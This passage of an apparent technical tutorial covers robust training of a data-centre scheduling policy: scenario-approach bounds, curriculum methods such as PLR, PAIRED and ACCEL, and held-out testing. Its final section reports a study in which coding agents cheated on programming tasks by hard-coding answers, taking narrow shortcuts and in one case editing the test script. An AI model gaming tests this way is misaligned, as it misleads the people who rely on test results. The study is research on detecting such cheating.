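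The weights also restore the original objective, in which rack failures count for only 1% of the score. A company that cares more about rack failures can use larger weights, but this risks the excessive caution that stress training caused in simulated driving.

### A guarantee for sampled constraints

The company may care less about the average than about how often something goes wrong. For example, it might keep some machines free for urgent jobs and want the smallest reserve that is enough on nearly every day. It could simulate $N$ days, find the reserve each day needs, and choose the largest.

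This is a simple case of the scenario approach, a method for optimisation under uncertain constraints. Each sampled scenario $\delta_i$ contributes one constraint, and the designer solves

$$\min_x\; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,\delta_i) \le 0, \quad i = 1,\dots,N,$$

where $x$ contains $d$ adjustable settings and $c(x)$ is the cost. Let $V$ be the probability that the solution violates the constraint of a newly drawn scenario. The bound of Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, is

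$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an event of frequency $\varepsilon$ happens fewer than $d$ times in $N$ draws. With one setting, it is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the calculation for rack failures applies again. A reserve chosen from 299 simulated days will, with 95% confidence, be too small on at most 1% of new days. For a violation rate of at most 5%, again with 95% confidence, the requirements are:

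| Adjustable settings | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 5 | 181 |
| 10 | 311 |

Calafiore (2016) gives a version of the bound whose sum runs one term further, to $d$, so it requires 93 scenarios for one setting instead of 59. He stresses that the bound holds for any probability distribution of the uncertain quantities.

The main condition is convexity, which means that the cost must be convex and that if two choices of settings satisfy a scenario's constraint, every mixture of them must too. The scenarios must also be drawn independently, and *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) adds the standard assumption that the problem always has exactly one best solution.

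Convexity ensures that at most $d$ of the scenarios are support constraints, meaning that removing one would change the solution. If we add a new scenario to the $N$ old ones and the old solution violates it, the new scenario must be a support constraint of the enlarged problem. At most $d$ of the $N+1$ scenarios can be support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to be the new one, so the average violation probability is at most $d/(N+1)$. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties of multi-stage and recursive scenario programs* (2014) notes that any known limit on the number of support constraints can replace $d$ in the bound.

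A neural network policy doesn't meet the convexity condition, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. The bound can still cover a few settings around a finished policy, such as the reserve. It also applies to some controllers that plan ahead by optimisation. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes controllers in which each scenario is a sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning period.

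Another option is to design with fewer scenarios, check the result on separate ones, and repeat both steps until a solution passes. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* calculates how many repetitions to expect.

### Replaying the scenarios that still have something to teach

The methods so far choose scenarios without looking at the policy. Several newer ones choose them according to how the policy is doing. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced one (PLR) that needs only a simulator with seeds:

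1. Decide at random whether to play a new seed or replay an old one. Replays become more common as training uses up the available seeds.
2. After each episode, score the seed by the average size of the critic's errors in predicting future reward.
3. Rank all the seeds by their latest scores. Most replays go to seeds near the top.
4. Choose the remaining replays by how long ago each seed last came up, because old scores describe an earlier version of the policy.

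A seed's score is low if the scheduling policy always succeeds or always fails on it, because the critic soon learns to predict the outcome. The score is high when the critic still predicts the outcome poorly, which typically happens on seeds at the limit of the policy's ability. With the settings used for Procgen, the top-ranked seed gets 99.9% of the score-based probability, but its score changes after each replay, so other seeds reach the top.

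Jiang and colleagues trained policies on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Scores on new levels were 28% higher on average with PLR than with uniform sampling, with a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 16 games. Combining PLR with a data augmentation method raised the average gain to 76%. In one maze task, PLR with 6,000 levels beat uniform sampling from all four billion, although this comparison used only three runs.

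### Looking for avoidable failures

A designer might instead train on the scenarios where the policy scores worst, but some of those are impossible. If every machine fails at once, no policy can finish the jobs. Regret avoids this problem by measuring how far the policy's score falls short of the best possible score in the same scenario. The regret is 0 on an impossible day when the policy scores 5 and no policy could score more, but 30 on a hard day when it scores 60 and 90 is possible.

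The best possible return is usually unknown. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) estimate it with a second policy. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the protagonist, which is the policy they want; the antagonist, which is the second policy; and a designer that builds environments.

1. The designer builds an environment, for example by placing walls one at a time.
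2. Both policies play several episodes in it.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training rewards the designer and the antagonist for a high estimate and the protagonist for a low one.

An impossible environment gives the designer no reward, because both policies fail. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the designer does best with the easiest environment that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the tasks get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret. When the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated and some policy can solve every solvable environment, minimising worst-case regret finds such a policy.

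In the PAIRED experiments, policies learned to find a goal among obstacles and were then tested in hand-designed mazes. The PAIRED policies solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and the one called Maze in 18%. Policies trained on random environments solved neither. Policies trained against a designer that only tried to lower their return solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

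Taking the antagonist's best return introduces an optimisation bias. Suppose both policies already schedule jobs perfectly, but random failures give each episode's return a standard deviation of 10. The best of five antagonist episodes will average 11.6 points above the mean, so the estimated regret is 11.6 when the true regret is zero. A designer network could earn reward just by making the environment more random. Using the same failures in every episode would remove this source of error.

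PAIRED has another weakness in practice. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) found that in a car-racing task, the designer often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

Replay can also aim for low worst-case regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that the original PLR does not guarantee this and shows how to modify it so that it does. The modified version uses new random levels only to estimate regret and trains only on replayed ones.

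### Editing difficult scenarios

Replay can't find a kind of scenario that the random generator hardly ever produces. Parker-Holder and colleagues' method, ACCEL, therefore edits scenarios as well as replaying them:

1. Fill a store with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Train the policy on a stored level with high estimated regret.
3. Make a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a wall.
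4. Run the policy on the new version without training on it, and store the version if its estimated regret is high.

For the data centre, an edit might move a failure ten minutes earlier or add one large job. The method assumes that small edits change regret only slightly, so scenarios similar to a useful one are likely to be useful too.

Parker-Holder and colleagues report that, after training on small mazes, ACCEL's policies solved 53% of random mazes of 51 by 51 squares, and PLR's solved 25%. In a walking task with pits, stairs and rough ground, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, almost three times PLR's result. On a separate set of extremely difficult terrains, ACCEL's success rate was 12% and PLR's was 1%.

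### What the regret estimates measure

PLR and ACCEL also have to estimate regret, commonly in one of two ways. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the policy did better than the critic predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's predictions from the highest return ever achieved on the level.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two scores for choosing training levels, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, in a simulated robot navigation task. It used 2,500 levels, spread evenly by success rate from never solved to always solved. Positive value loss was only weakly related to how much the policy could still learn from a level. Maximum Monte Carlo was unrelated to it and rose slightly with the success rate. Much of the training therefore went into levels that the policy had already mastered.

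One method measures learnability directly. If the policy solves a level with probability $p$, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a level it solves half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. By default, the method runs the policy on 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of the training levels come from this store and half are random, and the method rebuilds the store after every 50 updates. It beat PLR and ACCEL in a single-robot task on the levels where each policy did worst, although average scores over all levels were similar.

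True regret also worked well when Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it, so the problem is in the estimates. Their own score, however, requires a clear success or failure and many extra simulated episodes. For rewards without a clear success or failure, they suggest using the variance of returns on the same level. In the data centre, that would favour unpredictable scenarios unless every attempt used the same random failures.

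Learnability also performed poorly in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, where a few of the random mazes required the policy to fetch a key before it could reach the goal. PLR with either of the usual estimates did extremely badly. The paper proposes a new estimate based on lost opportunities. If the critic expected a total of 80 points halfway through an episode and the policy ended with 30, the policy probably lost about 50. An overconfident critic would make impossible levels look promising, so the method scores any level the policy has never solved as zero. That also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard.

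The new estimate made PLR the best of the existing methods on these mazes. A generator that builds each maze while the policy explores it did even better, and its advantage grew with maze size, but training with it took about four times as long.

A bad estimate of regret can make selecting levels worse than sampling them at random. In the maze experiments on pursuing the wrong goal, described in the CoinRun section, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the best possible return from the highest one achieved so far. In a game about keys and chests, policies rarely achieved a high return by chance on the informative levels, so these levels appeared to have little regret, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling. When a separate program calculated the exact best return, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. It also succeeded when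 the original generator made no informative levels, as long as its edits could create them.

For the data centre, an ordinary optimisation program could probably calculate the best schedule for small scenarios once all the jobs and failures are known. That schedule would be an upper limit on what the policy could achieve, because the policy doesn't know the future. Scenarios with unforeseeable failures would then seem to have high regret, and the method would select too many of them.

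Selecting scenarios also distorts how often each one occurs in training, as adding extra rack failures does. Jiang calls this "curriculum-induced covariate shift" and develops a version of PLR to correct it. Drawing half of the training scenarios at their real frequencies is simpler, but it only halves the distortion.

### Held-out tests in order of difficulty

After training, a series of tests can show what the policy depends on. Each test in the table changes more than the one before.

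| Test | Example for the data centre | What a drop in score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Same combinations, new job lengths and failure times | Memorised draws |
| New combinations | Combinations left out of training | Reliance on familiar combinations |
| New ranges | Loads above 95%, two racks failing | Reliance on the training range |
| Second simulator | Another program with its own model of the network | Simulator quirks |
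| Reality | A trial on a few real machines | Anything the other tests missed |

The 30 pairwise scenarios are a good test of how the policy handles new combinations. The policy can train on the other 330, which still contain every pair and triple, so only the full combinations are new. A harder test leaves a whole pair out of training, such as rack failures at 95% load, which removes 12 combinations from the training set.

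Scores don't always fall in this order. In tests by Dennis and colleagues, the arrangement of obstacles mattered more than their number. Policies from all the training methods did fairly well on two tests with numbers of obstacles outside the training range, but they struggled much more with mazes whose walls formed long corridors, a layout that random placement almost never produces.

Changing one thing at a time helps identify the cause of a drop in score. The second simulator should first run the same jobs and failures as the first, because otherwise a lower score could come from the simulator or the workload. It should also use different methods, since two programs built on the same network model may share its errors. Real trials are the most informative, but there are usually fewer of them. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 30 trials has a standard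 error of 5.5, so they can reveal only large problems.

### How a test set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased score only while nobody uses it to make decisions. Suppose a team makes one change to the scheduling policy every week for a year, and none of the changes has any real effect. The team scores all 53 versions, including the original, on the same 738 test scenarios and keeps the one with the highest score. With a standard deviation of 30 points per scenario and independent errors, each test score has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the chosen version will look about 2.5 points better than it is, or less if the versions' errors are strongly correlated.

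Drawing new simulator seeds takes only computing time, so the team can use a new set for every test. The other tests stay the same, and after a year of choosing versions that do well with two failed racks or in the second simulator, the team has fitted the policy to those conditions as well. It could reserve one failure pattern and one batch of real trials for a single use at the end.

Picking the worst cases creates a similar bias. Suppose a policy solves each of 10,000 scenarios with probability 0.9, and the team tries every scenario ten times. The worst 100 will average about 58% success, purely through bad luck. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this error by running the policy again on the worst levels and reporting only the second result.

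### Held-out tests compared with a model judge

When a policy writes computer programs, another language model can read each program and judge whether it solves the problem in general. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared such judges with held-out tests. They gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. They held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and put the rest in a file that the agents could read.

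Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Gabor and colleagues classed seven as cheating, mostly with answers written directly into the program, and three as shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, a shortcut by Claude Code passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. The held-out cases came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gap.

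On the 145 clearly stated problems, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one program by Codex or Claude Code as cheating and missed no known case of cheating. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added very little to what the judge detected. The other nine problems had faulty tests or rejected some correct answers. On these, the judge did worse, wrongly flagging two programs and missing two cases of cheating, partly because it wasn't given the test cases.

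This evidence is limited. Only 12 programs in the judge comparison were confirmed cases of cheating, and the researchers didn't check every program that all the methods had passed. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did much worse on larger software projects. Held-out tests require fewer resources than a judge. On the clearly stated problems, only one program classed as cheating passed all of them, and it was a correct program whose author had edited the test script.

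A judge would have less evidence in the data centre case, because nobody can read a scheduling rule from a network's weights. It could examine logs of the policy's decisions, but memorised decisions may look just like sensible ones. Running the policy on new seeds would distinguish them.
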